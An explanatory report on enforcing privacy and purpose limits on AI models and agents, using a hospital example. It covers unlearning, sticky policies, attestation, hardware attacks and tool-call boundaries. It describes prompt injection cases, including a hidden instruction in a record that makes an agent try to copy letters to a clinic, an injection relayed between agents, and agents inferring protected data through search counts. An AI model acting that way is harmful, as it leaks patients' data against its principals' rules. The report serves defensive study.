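### Deleting data that have shaped a model

Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned its model on drafts and signed letters, and a former patient successfully requests that her data be erased. The hospital can delete her letters from the training files, but the weights contain no separate entry for her that it could delete. Each of her letters slightly changed a very large number of parameters, and so did everyone else's letters.

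The most thorough remedy, exact unlearning, is to train again without her letters. This is practical for the hospital if it has kept the original model and the rest of the training data, since it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. But its own rule required it to delete the unsigned drafts after 30 days. If it obeyed, it can no longer rebuild the training set and can only discard the fine-tuned model. For the developer of a large general model, repeating all the training for each request would be too expensive.

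Researchers have therefore developed approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights. A simple version trains the model further to minimise

L(keep) − λ · L(forget)

where L is the model's prediction error on a set of texts and λ sets how strongly the second term counts. The training keeps the error low on the texts that the model should retain and raises it on the texts that it should forget. According to *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), most methods depend on such a predefined set of things to forget, and a central challenge is to make the forgetting extend beyond it. That paper concerns harmful content, but the hospital has a similar problem. It can list the letters addressed to the patient and still miss her mother's letter, which mentions the daughter's illness.

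Raising a model's error on a text does not necessarily remove the information from the model. Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues (2026) presented evidence that a model can appear to have forgotten something and recover it after a little further training. *TRACE* (2026) describes attacks that reconstruct text after approximate unlearning. Anyone who holds the weights can try such attacks for as long as they like, whereas the user of a hosted model can send only the requests the operator allows.

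Even exact unlearning can leak removed data if an earlier version of the model survives. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) showed that an attacker who can query both the old and new versions can use the differences to extract some of that data. The hospital therefore also has to delete the old weights and every backup.

Suppose instead that a supplier trained the model and says it has removed the patient's letters. The hospital cannot confirm this by examining the weights. In 2022, Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed that different datasets can produce the same weights, so the weights alone do not prove which data was used. They concluded that an auditor can verify only claims about the procedure a developer followed. The auditor would have to check how the supplier retrained the model, much as an auditor of ordinary files checks that the deletion commands ran.

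The EU member states' proposed fallback for stray health data is to keep them out of a model's outputs. Outsiders can also check whether this duty is met, at least by sampling outputs, although the data could remain in the model's weights.

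## Sticky policies for data and for model weights

When the hospital sends patient records to a supplier, the software that controlled access to them stays at the hospital. The supplier gets a file and a contract, which the people who handle the file may never have read. In 2002, Günter Karjoth, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner proposed that privacy preferences should stay attached to the data they concern when the data moves. Computer scientists call preferences attached in this way a sticky policy. The 2002 proposal included no strong way to bind the policy to the data, so a recipient could delete the policy and keep the data.

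Pearson and Casassa Mont, in *Sticky Policies*, use encryption to make this harder. They developed their scheme at HP Labs around 2011, partly within EnCoRe, a British research project on managing consent. A policy can list the permitted purposes, the machines or networks on which the recipient may use the data, and duties such as deleting the data after a set time. It also names one or more trust authorities, which withhold the decryption key until the recipient accepts the policy.

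### Exchanging a promise for a key

Suppose the hospital sends a record to the company that runs its drafting application. The policy allows only treatment and requires deletion within 30 days. With ordinary public-key encryption, the exchange works as follows:

1. The hospital generates a random key K and encrypts the record with it.
2. It computes a hash of the policy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It encrypts K and the hash together so that only the trust authority can open them, and signs the resulting packet.
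3. The company receives the policy, the encrypted record and the packet. It can read the policy but not the record.
4. The company sends the policy and the packet to the trust authority. The record does not have to go there.
5. The authority opens the packet, checks that the hash matches the policy, and decides whether the company qualifies. It may demand a signed promise, consult a blacklist or test the company's machine.
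6. If the company passes, the authority logs the promise and sends K, encrypted so that only the company can open it.

In symbols, the hospital sends

policy, E(K, record), P, Sign(hospital, P)

where P = E(authority, K ‖ h(policy))

E(k, x) is x encrypted with the key k, h is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If the company changed "treatment" to "any purpose", step 5 would fail because the hash would no longer match. The company also could not make a new packet for the changed policy, because it does not know K.

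The hospital can encrypt each field with a different key, so a billing firm can read an address but not a diagnosis. A company that passes the record on can add restrictions to the policy. EnCoRe also keeps a registry of where each patient's data went. If a patient withdraws consent, the system sends the change to every organisation in the registry, though in batches rather than immediately.

### What the encryption guarantees

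Only some of the scheme's protection comes from cryptography:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The company cannot read the record before it has K | The encryption |
| Nobody can swap the policy unnoticed | The hash and the hospital's signature |
| Only a company that qualifies receives K | The trust authority's honesty and the quality of its checks |
| The hospital can later show what the company promised | The authority's log |
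| The company uses the record only for treatment | The company's promise |

Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge that decryption breaks the binding between the policy and the data. The company can then paste the record into a spreadsheet that has no policy attached. The log shows that the company promised on 3 March to use the record only for treatment, which would help the hospital in court, but it doesn't show what the company did with the record afterwards. In terms of the enforcement grades, the scheme prevents the company from reading the record before it agrees to the policy, but relies on the company's promise after that.

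The trust authority is also a risk because it learns K and can read any encrypted record it obtains. The hospital can reduce this risk by splitting K among several authorities so that, for example, any two of three can reconstruct it but one alone cannot. This also keeps records available when one authority is offline.

### Trusted hardware at the recipient

The company's promise matters less if its software cannot break it. In a variant of the scheme, the trust authority asks for attestation, which is signed evidence from the company's hardware about which software is running. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each program before running it. A security chip signs the list of hashes, and the authority compares it with the hashes of approved programs. The authority could then release K only to a machine running a record viewer that has no export button and deletes everything on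 day 30.

This is the client-side monitor that Park and Sandhu thought necessary for content that leaves the server, plus evidence that the client is running it. Pearson and Casassa Mont judged that the protection available at the time either scaled poorly or made unrealistic demands on the recipient's hardware and operating system. Even with perfect viewing software, the person reading the record can photograph the screen or write down a phone number.

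Film companies have tried to solve the same problem with digital rights management (DRM), which encrypts a film and lets only approved players decrypt it. But the player contains the keys and sits in the home of the person it is supposed to restrict. In 1999, programmers released a tool that broke the encryption on DVDs. Later schemes relied on trusted hardware, including a feature of Intel processors called SGX. Intel dropped SGX from its new consumer processors in 2021, and a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk suggests that DRM on desktop computers was not enough to sustain the technology.

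The hospital is in a better position than a film studio. A studio sells to millions of strangers, and one person who manages to copy a film can supply all the others. The hospital deals with a few named suppliers that it can audit and sue, and a leak of one patient's record does not expose other patients' records.

### Labels that follow data inside one company

Within its own systems, an organisation can make its software carry the policy along at every step. This is called information-flow control. Its basic rule is that an output must be at least as restricted as everything that influenced it. If L(x) is the set of restrictions on x, a program that computes z from x and y must satisfy

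L(z) ⊇ L(x) ∪ L(y)

A table that combines patient records marked "treatment only" with an unrestricted price list is therefore also "treatment only". The rule also applies when restricted data affects an output without being copied into it. If a program selects the addresses of patients with diabetes, the mailing list contains no diagnoses, but anyone who knows how the program chose the addresses can infer that everyone on the list has diabetes, so it needs the same label as the records.

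Meta has built a system of this kind called Policy Zones. The company previously relied on access lists and checks at individual points in its code, which meant keeping data for different purposes in separate datasets and auditing them repeatedly. According to Meta (2024), this approach did not scale once purpose limits applied across dozens of systems.

Meta (2025) illustrates Policy Zones with data about messages, such as delivery times, which the company uses to train spam filters. An engineer labels the source of the data MESSAGING_DATA, and a central configuration lists the purposes allowed for that label. When someone runs a database query, a parser identifies the tables it reads and writes. A decision point then checks that the purpose is allowed and that the output table also has the label. If so, it issues a signed token, which the data warehouse verifies before releasing anything.

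If the check fails, engineers can label the output, block the flow, or "reclassify" it, declaring that the restricted data does not really reach the output. A new rule starts in logging mode, where the system reports violations without blocking them, so engineers can first repair existing programs that enforcement would otherwise break.

Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, which shows that such a system can run at very large scale. But these figures measure activity, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 account gives a rate of missed violations. Integrating the system took years, and Meta says that a single complex requirement may involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

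### Where the labels go wrong

The basic rule restricts too much. The number of messages sent worldwide on a given day is computed from restricted data but reveals almost nothing about any person. If every such total keeps its label, and so does everything computed from it, much of the warehouse becomes unusable for ordinary work, a problem engineers call label creep.

Reclassification is the remedy, but it reintroduces human judgment. Meta permits it, for example, after a transformation adds statistical noise or after experts review the flow. One mistaken approval removes the restriction from the output and from everything that later programs derive from it. Meta originally wrote detailed rules that covered most exceptions, but engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked them. Meta then switched to simple labels and moved the exceptions into the reclassification process.

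The parser also cannot analyze some programs because they are written in a general programming language instead of a database query language. Meta has built special connections for some of these and still keeps data physically separate for others.

The first label can be wrong as well. A field called "age" may hold a person's age or the age of a temporary file. If a system mistakes a person's age for a file's, later checks can let the data through even when they work correctly. In one system described by Meta (2026), fixed rules classify about 85% of cases, and a language model handles the rest, which are new or ambiguous. People must approve any new rule that could change how sensitive data are protected.

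Even when the data labels are correct, the purpose they are compared with is also a label. Waye (2025), *Policy Zones*, a talk by one of Meta's engineers, lists translating privacy restrictions into code among the main challenges. For model training, Meta uses a "model type" that states the business purpose of the work. Like any declared purpose, it can be false, for example if an engineer trains an advertising model under the type meant for spam filters.

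### Labels in prompts, summaries and training runs

Language models make label creep worse because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced which words of the answer. The safe choice is to give the whole answer every label in the prompt. If a doctor asks the hospital's model about a patient's allergy and then asks for a blank letter template in the same conversation, the template inherits the patient's label even if it contains nothing about her.

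The software around the model has to do this labelling, since the model only receives and produces text. Meta (2025) says that its tracking system records which model a program calls, what goes in and what comes back. The hospital could use such a record to attach "treatment only" to each draft. The label would last as long as the draft stayed inside connected systems. If a doctor retyped two sentences into an email on a personal phone, the email would not carry the label. The signed letter would also lose it when sent to the family doctor, unless the family doctor's software supported the same labels.

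Summaries raise the reclassification problem again. A program could produce both "The ward discharged 212 patients in May" and "The ward discharged one patient with this rare disease in May" by counting rows, but the first is probably safe to release and the second may identify someone. The hospital can set a minimum group size for such counts, but a free-text summary has no rows to count, so a person or another model has to judge whether it is safe to release.

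The simplest time to check whether training data may be used is before the job starts. Meta starts a job that uses protected data only if every dataset in it is permitted for the job's purpose. Policy Zones then infers a label for the trained model from its training data. Within one company, this achieves part of what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to require, because the model remains tied to the purpose of its training data.

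If the hospital applied the basic rule strictly to its fine-tuned model, every output would be "treatment only", since the patients' letters influenced the weights and the weights influence every output. This is harmless for discharge letters, which have that restriction anyway, but a canteen menu written by the same model would also be restricted to treatment, which would be absurd.

Labelling whole models also cannot remove one patient's influence, which is the unlearning problem again. The label is only an entry about a file in the company's records, so an employee who copies the weights to a home laptop gets a model that works just as well without the label.

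### Releasing weights only to approved software

A developer can encrypt the weights and release the key much as a trust authority does. Suppose the hospital wants to run a developer's private model on its own servers, and the developer wants every request logged and no more than 60 drafts a day per doctor. A system of this kind would work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the hospital.
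2. The hospital starts a confidential virtual machine, a section of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest by encrypting its memory. A similar mode on the graphics chip protects the weights during computation.
3. The processor measures the software in the virtual machine, by computing its hash, and signs a report.
4. The developer's key server compares the report with its list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only that virtual machine can open.
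5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and begins to answer requests.

If the hospital's administrator removed the log or the daily limit from the software, the software's hash would change and the key server would not send the key. The developer could also make the software request a new key every month, and could then end the hospital's use by not sending one. On a network without an internet connection, somebody would have to carry the requests out and the keys in.

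This gives a developer some of the control it has over a hosted model, while the patient data stay at the hospital. It does not help with open weights, which anyone can already read. It can enforce only conditions that the approved software can check, so those conditions are deployment restrictions.

### What attestation proves

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many AI agents inside one confidential virtual machine on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. It is designed to protect users from a cloud company that might read or alter their data. Omega's attestation report covers the platform, the graphics chip, the model, the agent's code, the policy, the user's input and the result. A user can therefore check that an answer came from a particular model running under a particular policy.

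Bodea and colleagues used a program that analyses security protocols to prove that if a user successfully verifies the report, a genuine Omega system computed the result in the stated configuration. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. The prototype they measured ran without one of the design's isolation layers and without its trusted start-up procedure.

The extra checking adds an acceptable delay. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6 seconds, but a system can reuse most of this work between requests. Each step of an agent's task took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of separation.

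None of this establishes what the output is for. Suppose a ward doctor and a marketing employee with a borrowed login each ask the hospital's attested application for a letter recommending physiotherapy. The attestation reports for both requests show the approved model, code and policy. They also contain hashes of the prompts and letters, so an auditor could confirm that nobody had altered the stored copies. But the reports don't record who reads the letters after they leave the protected machine, or why.

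Omega also enforces rules on the agents' tools, such as a list of permitted email addresses. Attestation makes these rules more trustworthy by showing that the enforcement point is running.

However, attestation may not establish which machine is on the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. It reports that an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer that wants its model to run only in the hospital's data centre therefore needs more than a report that the software is correct.

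### Attacks on trusted hardware

All these schemes depend on the processor keeping its secrets and signing only true reports. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Wiretap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which somebody with access to the machine places a small device between the processor and its memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives the cost of the first two attacks, and The Hacker News (2025) gives the cost of TEE.fail. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another attack that uses a small device, and *Mior* (2026) presented one that needs only software.

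| Attack | Year | Physical access | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap | 2025 | Needed | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Needed | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Needed | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | 2026 | Needed briefly | $159 in parts |
| Mior | 2026 | Not needed | No special hardware |

The first two attacks worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the current type, and Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

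Forged attestation is the most serious result for encrypted weights. With DDRop, an attacker can run any software in a virtual machine on an Intel processor and obtain a valid report that describes approved software instead. A key server that relied on this report would send the key to the attacker, and checking the report more carefully would not help because its signature is genuine.

Neither Intel nor AMD promises protection against physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

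That exclusion is easier to accept for a hospital that rents a cloud server to process patient records. The attacker would have to be, say, a dishonest technician at the cloud company, which has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. The exclusion is much harder to accept for a developer whose encrypted weights run on a customer's own machines, because the customer is the party the scheme is supposed to restrict and has physical access to the hardware. A hospital is unlikely to attack its own servers just to write advertisements with the model, but a competitor or a government might well do so to obtain a valuable model, since one readable copy of the weights, as with a film, can supply everyone.

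The vendors' exclusion does not cover *Mior*, an attack on the AMD technology that Omega uses. It lets whoever controls the host software read and alter a protected machine's memory, or forge its attestation. The technology's main purpose is to protect customers from that party. *SKYFALL*, another attack by privileged software, extracts data from AMD's confidential virtual machines, and AMD has registered the flaw as a vulnerability.

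Manufacturers can sometimes fix such flaws with an update, but a key server also has to stop trusting machines that have not installed it, and that can take a long time. After researchers disclosed flaws in Intel's SGX in 2022, vulnerable machines continued to pass attestation as trusted for months, according to Unmitigated Risk.

A developer can reduce the physical risk by requiring the customer to use servers in a third party's data centre, with locked racks and a record of every visit. The developer then relies on the data centre's staff as well as the chip, and the hospital no longer keeps its patient records only on machines it controls.

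## Enforcing policies on AI agents that use tools

A language model that only answers questions produces text, and a monitor has to infer how someone will use it. An agent also produces requests to act. To send a discharge letter, for example, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use, such as send(letter, address). Only the software around the model can carry out the call, and it can first check with a separate program whether the call is allowed.

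Checking an agent's tool calls with a separate program returns to the older architecture of decision and enforcement points. Unlike the model, the program at the tool boundary can qualify as a reference monitor, because it can be small enough to test, it receives every call if the agent has no other route to the hospital's systems, and text in a prompt cannot rewrite it. It can also check definite values, such as a recipient's address, whereas a filter on a chat window can check only prose.

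### Rules in the prompt and rules at the boundary

Many developers instead rely on "Pretty Please" rules in the agent's prompt. Baracaldo says they are appealing because anyone can state any rule in plain language, and the agent will appear to follow it. She accepts such instructions as guidance because they help the model plan. But she advises developers to match the mechanism to the rule, and not to leave a precise rule to the model when a program could enforce it. For example, a conventional program can remove social security numbers, but only a model can judge whether an answer flatters the user, and it will sometimes be wrong.

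Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured how much the location of a rule matters. They gave agents running on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI 71 office tasks in simulated versions of two business systems. Some agents had no rules about handling data, some had six rules in the prompt, and some had the same six rules plus a boundary that checked each call and removed protected data from the reply. An AI model judged whether the agents had completed the tasks.

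| Share of runs in which | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these happened | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
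| The agent did permitted work without a leak or forbidden change | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt made the agents reveal less protected data in their answers, but the agents still read nearly as much of it. An agent that has read a diagnosis can use it in a later step even if it never repeats it to the user. When a second model reviewed the agents' messages afterwards, 58.6% of runs with one of the models still failed, because the agent had already received the data or made the change.

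The boundary also stopped agents from finishing some tasks, partly by design. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy prohibited or held for approval, and none of these counted as completed. Agents completed 71.7% of the tasks in which the boundary only removed part of the exchange, and 90.0% of the five in which it changed nothing. Millstone and colleagues chose tasks in which the policy should intervene, so their results don't show how often a boundary would obstruct ordinary work. Some scenarios also appeared in more versions than others. When the researchers weighted all scenarios equally, the boundary still reduced failures by 41 percentage points, compared with 57 without the reweighting.

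### Facts that the model does not have

A rule in a prompt is of little use to an agent that lacks the facts needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an office agent to share a folder of onboarding documents with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. The reference sheet is a staffing plan that the personnel department put there temporarily, and only that department and managers may read it. Neither the file's name nor the tool's reply indicates this.

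Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 harmless counterparts, and ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on them. The basic prompt urged the agent to get things done without unnecessary questions, which probably increased the number of violations. With this prompt, the models broke the organisation's rules in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). Adding the general rules to the prompt cut this to 122 runs (40.7%), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still breaking the rules in 25% of its risky cases and the small model GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. Even then, the models had no information about which documents were restricted.

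Sentinel, Wu and Gong's separate enforcement layer, keeps that information in a map of the organisation's people, documents, projects and groups. The map records who may read each document, how sensitive the document is and whether each contact is still active. When the agent proposes an outgoing action, Sentinel applies the action to a temporary copy of the map and checks the result against seven rules, one of which requires every recipient to be active. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

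People labelled the agents' actual behaviour under the basic prompt, and Sentinel's verdicts matched the labels in 93.0% of runs. It raised five false alarms and failed to block 37 of 304 violations, though it asked for clarification in ten of those. A simple filter that searched the visible text for sensitive words and figures was right in 68.8% of runs and caught only 40% of the violations.

This comparison favours Sentinel, because Wu and Gong designed both the system and the test and gave Sentinel a complete map. In a separate simulation, Sentinel caught every violation with a complete map, but only 87% on average after the researchers deleted a random tenth of the entries, and 52% after they deleted half. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of enforcing rules outside the model from the benefit of having more facts. A model that could look up who may read each document might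 also break fewer rules, although nothing would force it to act on what it found.

The hospital's boundary would be as vulnerable to out-of-date records as ABAC is. If a family doctor retired last month and nobody updated the register, the boundary would allow a letter to the wrong practice.

### One discharge letter at the boundary

Millstone and colleagues' design has two layers of policy. The party responsible for the data, here the hospital, writes an owner policy that sets the most any agent may do. Whoever builds a particular agent can add an agent policy, which can only narrow the owner policy. The agent's login to the records system sets a further limit, so that roughly

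permitted calls = login ∩ owner policy ∩ agent policy

where ∩ means that a call must be in all three sets. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a careless developer cannot use the agent policy to grant something that the hospital has withheld.

Suppose a ward doctor asks the agent to write a discharge letter after a knee operation and send it to the patient's family doctor. The record contains a scanned note in which a private clinic has hidden an instruction to send it a copy of every letter. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. In this example, the agent follows the instruction, and its calls reach the boundary one by one:

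| Proposed call | What the boundary finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's record | The doctor is treating this patient | Permit, but remove billing details from the reply |
| Search for other knee patients to compare their recovery | The owner policy allows searches for audits, but this agent's policy does not allow searches | Deny |
| Save a draft | The draft stays in the patient's file | Permit |
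| Send the draft to the family doctor and the clinic | The clinic is not the registered family doctor | Deny |
| Send the draft to the family doctor only | No doctor has signed the draft | Hold |

The boundary gets the identities of the doctor and the agent from the hospital's platform. If they came from the call itself, the agent could claim to be a different agent with wider permissions.

When the doctor signs, the boundary releases the held call. The approval has to cover the exact text and recipient, or the agent could get a signature for one letter and send another. Millstone and colleagues include this requirement in their design, but their experiment tested only whether the boundary held calls, not whether it released them safely.

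These checks don't test why the doctor requested the letter, so a letter recommending the hospital's own physiotherapy at the marketing office's request would pass them all.

### Who writes the rules

The hospital can write a few rules by hand for one agent that drafts letters. But a general office agent receives many kinds of requests, and a rule that suits one may be wrong for another. Deleting emails is appropriate if the user wants to clear out a mailbox, but not if the user only wants a summary.

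*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task before the agent starts. This model receives the request and some context that outsiders cannot easily manipulate, such as colleagues' addresses. It does not receive the contents of emails, because an attacker could have hidden instructions there. A conventional program then enforces the policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the generated policy prohibited deletion and let the agent send messages only from the user's account, to company addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line.

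Tsai and Bagdasarian tested this on 20 office tasks with an older Google model:

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, prohibiting only deletion | 12.2 |
| Generated for each task | 12.0 |
| Fixed, prohibiting all changes | 0.0 |

The agent completed about as many tasks under the generated policies as under the permissive fixed policy. Unlike the fixed policy, the generated policies also stopped the agent from following a message in the mailbox that asked it to forward security emails, unless the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

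But if the model misunderstands a vague request, the program will enforce the wrong policy just as strictly. Suppose a doctor asks the agent to "sort out Mrs Keller's discharge". The model has to guess whether this includes sending her details to a physiotherapy clinic. A wrong guess either discloses her details unnecessarily or leaves her without an appointment. For other requests, nobody could write a precise policy in advance. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of carrying out the tasks in a manager's email, which the policy-writing model is not allowed to read. Each rule comes with a written reason, so users can review a policy before the task begins, but doing this for every task takes time.

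A policy generated from a request also favours whoever made the request. If a marketing employee asks the agent to write to former knee patients about private physiotherapy, an accurate policy for that task will permit it. Generated policies can protect users from an agent that strays from its task, but the hospital needs an owner policy that the generated policy can only narrow to protect patients from the users.

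Another approach is to learn the rules from an agent's normal behaviour. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) recorded 60 ordinary runs of each of two applications and turned them into rules resembling ABAC policies. The rules specify patterns that a tool's inputs must match, limits such as hours of use, and the order in which the agent may call its tools. For example, the rule for one file-reading tool allowed its use only between 07:33 and 20:25.

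In a test with 80 legitimate and 20 misleading requests, the system missed two misleading requests and wrongly rejected eight legitimate ones. Another six legitimate requests failed because the model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools, and the system correctly flagged these errors. These error rates are rough because the test had so few cases.

The method forbids whatever is unusual. If the hospital recorded only daytime discharges, the agent might be unable to send an urgent transfer letter at three in the morning. The method also assumes that nobody misuses the agent during the recording period. If the marketing office had used the agent then, the system would have learned to treat that use as normal.

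Organisations could also extract rules from documents they already have. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, gave models the design documents of two company applications and compared the extracted rules with rules written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules for a personnel application and 19.4% of those for a security application. Newer models would probably find more, but their interpretation of a vague sentence would still be a guess. In this design, engineers review the extracted policy before anyone uses it. In the study, they requested small changes to both policies.

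### Rules about sequences of actions

The signature rule in the hospital example depends on what happened before the agent tried to send the letter. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the violations organisations worry about most also depend on what the agent did earlier. Reading a database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an agent that reads confidential data and then emails an outsider may be leaking it. Ordinary access control can block either tool, but its rules usually don't depend on the order in which the agent uses them.

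They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, including its registered purpose. P is the path, meaning everything the agent has done so far in the task, and s is the action it proposes next. Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy.

Ordinary access control is the special case in which the policy depends only on the agent and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1. A rule in a prompt changes which actions the agent is likely to propose but does not evaluate any of them, so it is not a policy in this sense.

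The hospital's signature rule would return 1 if s sends a letter and P contains no signature, and 0 otherwise. The shared record matters when agents work together. Suppose the marketing office's agent asks the ward's agent for the addresses of patients who might benefit from exercise classes. The marketing agent has read no medical records, and the ward agent has sent nothing outside the hospital. A check can detect the violation only if Σ records that the ward agent chose the addresses after reading diagnoses.

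To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that the action violates at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each return 0.1, v is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the system might block an action even though no single policy rates it as very risky. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although two policies may depend on the same fact. The results are also hard to interpret, because organisations rarely have enough labelled violations to estimate real probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their own company Kyvvu's software produces severity scores instead. They report no experiments. However, most of the rules they expect organisations to need are simple tests that don't require probabilities, such as whether an approval has occurred.

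Sentinel shows how a boundary can enforce a rule about a sequence of actions. In one case, a user asks the agent to read a document written for a partner company, then read a confidential financial report, and then email the partner a summary of both. Sentinel permits both readings and adds each document to a list. When the agent tries to send the email, Sentinel treats every document on the list as one that could reach the recipient, and blocks the email because the financial report is internal.

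Sentinel would block the email even if the summary used nothing from the report. This is label creep again, and it gets worse the longer a session lasts. The hospital could limit it by starting a new session for every letter, so that one patient's record doesn't restrict what the agent can write about the next patient.

A list of documents does not include information that the agent infers from other clues. In one of Millstone and colleagues' trials, the boundary hid email addresses but let the agent filter searches by them. The agent counted how many addresses contained "@partner", then "yara", then "singh", and used the counts to work out protected information. An agent that may not read diagnoses could likewise search for patients with diabetes and a particular date of birth, and see whether the count was zero or one. The hospital could hide small counts or limit the number of related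 searches, but Millstone and colleagues tested neither remedy.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

The boundary in the hospital example blocked the letter to the clinic because the address broke a rule. But an instruction hidden in a record could also lead the agent to make tool calls that break no rule but that nobody asked for. Other designs are therefore meant to prevent untrusted text from influencing which calls the agent makes.

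The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It would handle the discharge letter like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the doctor's request and writes a short program, which reads the record, has a letter drafted, saves it and sends it to the registered family doctor.
2. Separate software runs the program and stores the record in a variable. The privileged model never reads the record.
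3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, turns the record into a letter.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the values came from. A rule could say, for example, that text derived from a record may go only to the patient's family doctor.

The instruction in the scanned note cannot add the clinic as a recipient, because the privileged model chose the recipients before anything read the note. The instruction could still affect the letter's wording, so the doctor has to read the draft.

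*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing a comparable number of tasks. More recent results show a larger drop in task completion when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in systems where one agent assigns work to others. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. But on a separate set of 112 professional tasks, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write a program for data it has not seen, so developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

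The average attack rate also hides large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of attempts on the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had few successful attacks to prevent on the two strongest models in this test. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the test used fixed attacks, and that in other tests, attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model.

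The remaining successful attacks all exploited messages between agents. In a demonstration, a user asks a system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in the database to email the data elsewhere. The first agent treats the database text as untrusted but includes it in a message to a second agent, which sends notifications. The second agent trusts the whole message as instructions from its user and sends the extra email, so the attack succeeds even though each agent follows its own rules.

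Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. After this change, no attack succeeded, and the completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average, or by less than one point for the two strongest models. Their tests used no rules about where data may go, so the results show that CaMeL can stop an attacker from taking control of an agent, but not how well it would enforce a limit on the use of patient records.

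FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels everything the agent processes for confidentiality and trustworthiness. The agent can still plan step by step, but a policy can stop it from sending messages to outsiders once it has read, for example, an untrusted email. To avoid restricting the agent unnecessarily, FIDES stores untrusted material in variables that the agent doesn't read directly. If the agent needs a fact from one, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format. There is very little room for a hidden instruction if the answer can only be "yes" or "no".

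With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same policy checks, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. With the checks switched off, its additional machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%, and attacks succeeded. The protection therefore comes from the policy checks, while the variables let the agent complete more tasks with those checks on.

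The hospital could use FIDES to label text derived from a record "treatment only" and block any tool call that would send it to the marketing office, even if the agent had reworded it. The hospital would still have to decide which recipients and tools count as part of treatment.

### Ways around the boundary

A check on tool calls does not cover what the agent writes to its user. Sentinel doesn't monitor these replies, and Millstone and colleagues say their boundary cannot control the agent's final text either. A marketing employee with access to the ward's agent could ask which patients had knee operations and copy the names from the screen. To prevent this, the hospital has to keep the names from reaching the agent.

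Even that does not always work. In four of the 1,065 runs that used Millstone and colleagues' full boundary, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that it had never received. The agent had worked out the address from the person's name and the company's usual email format.
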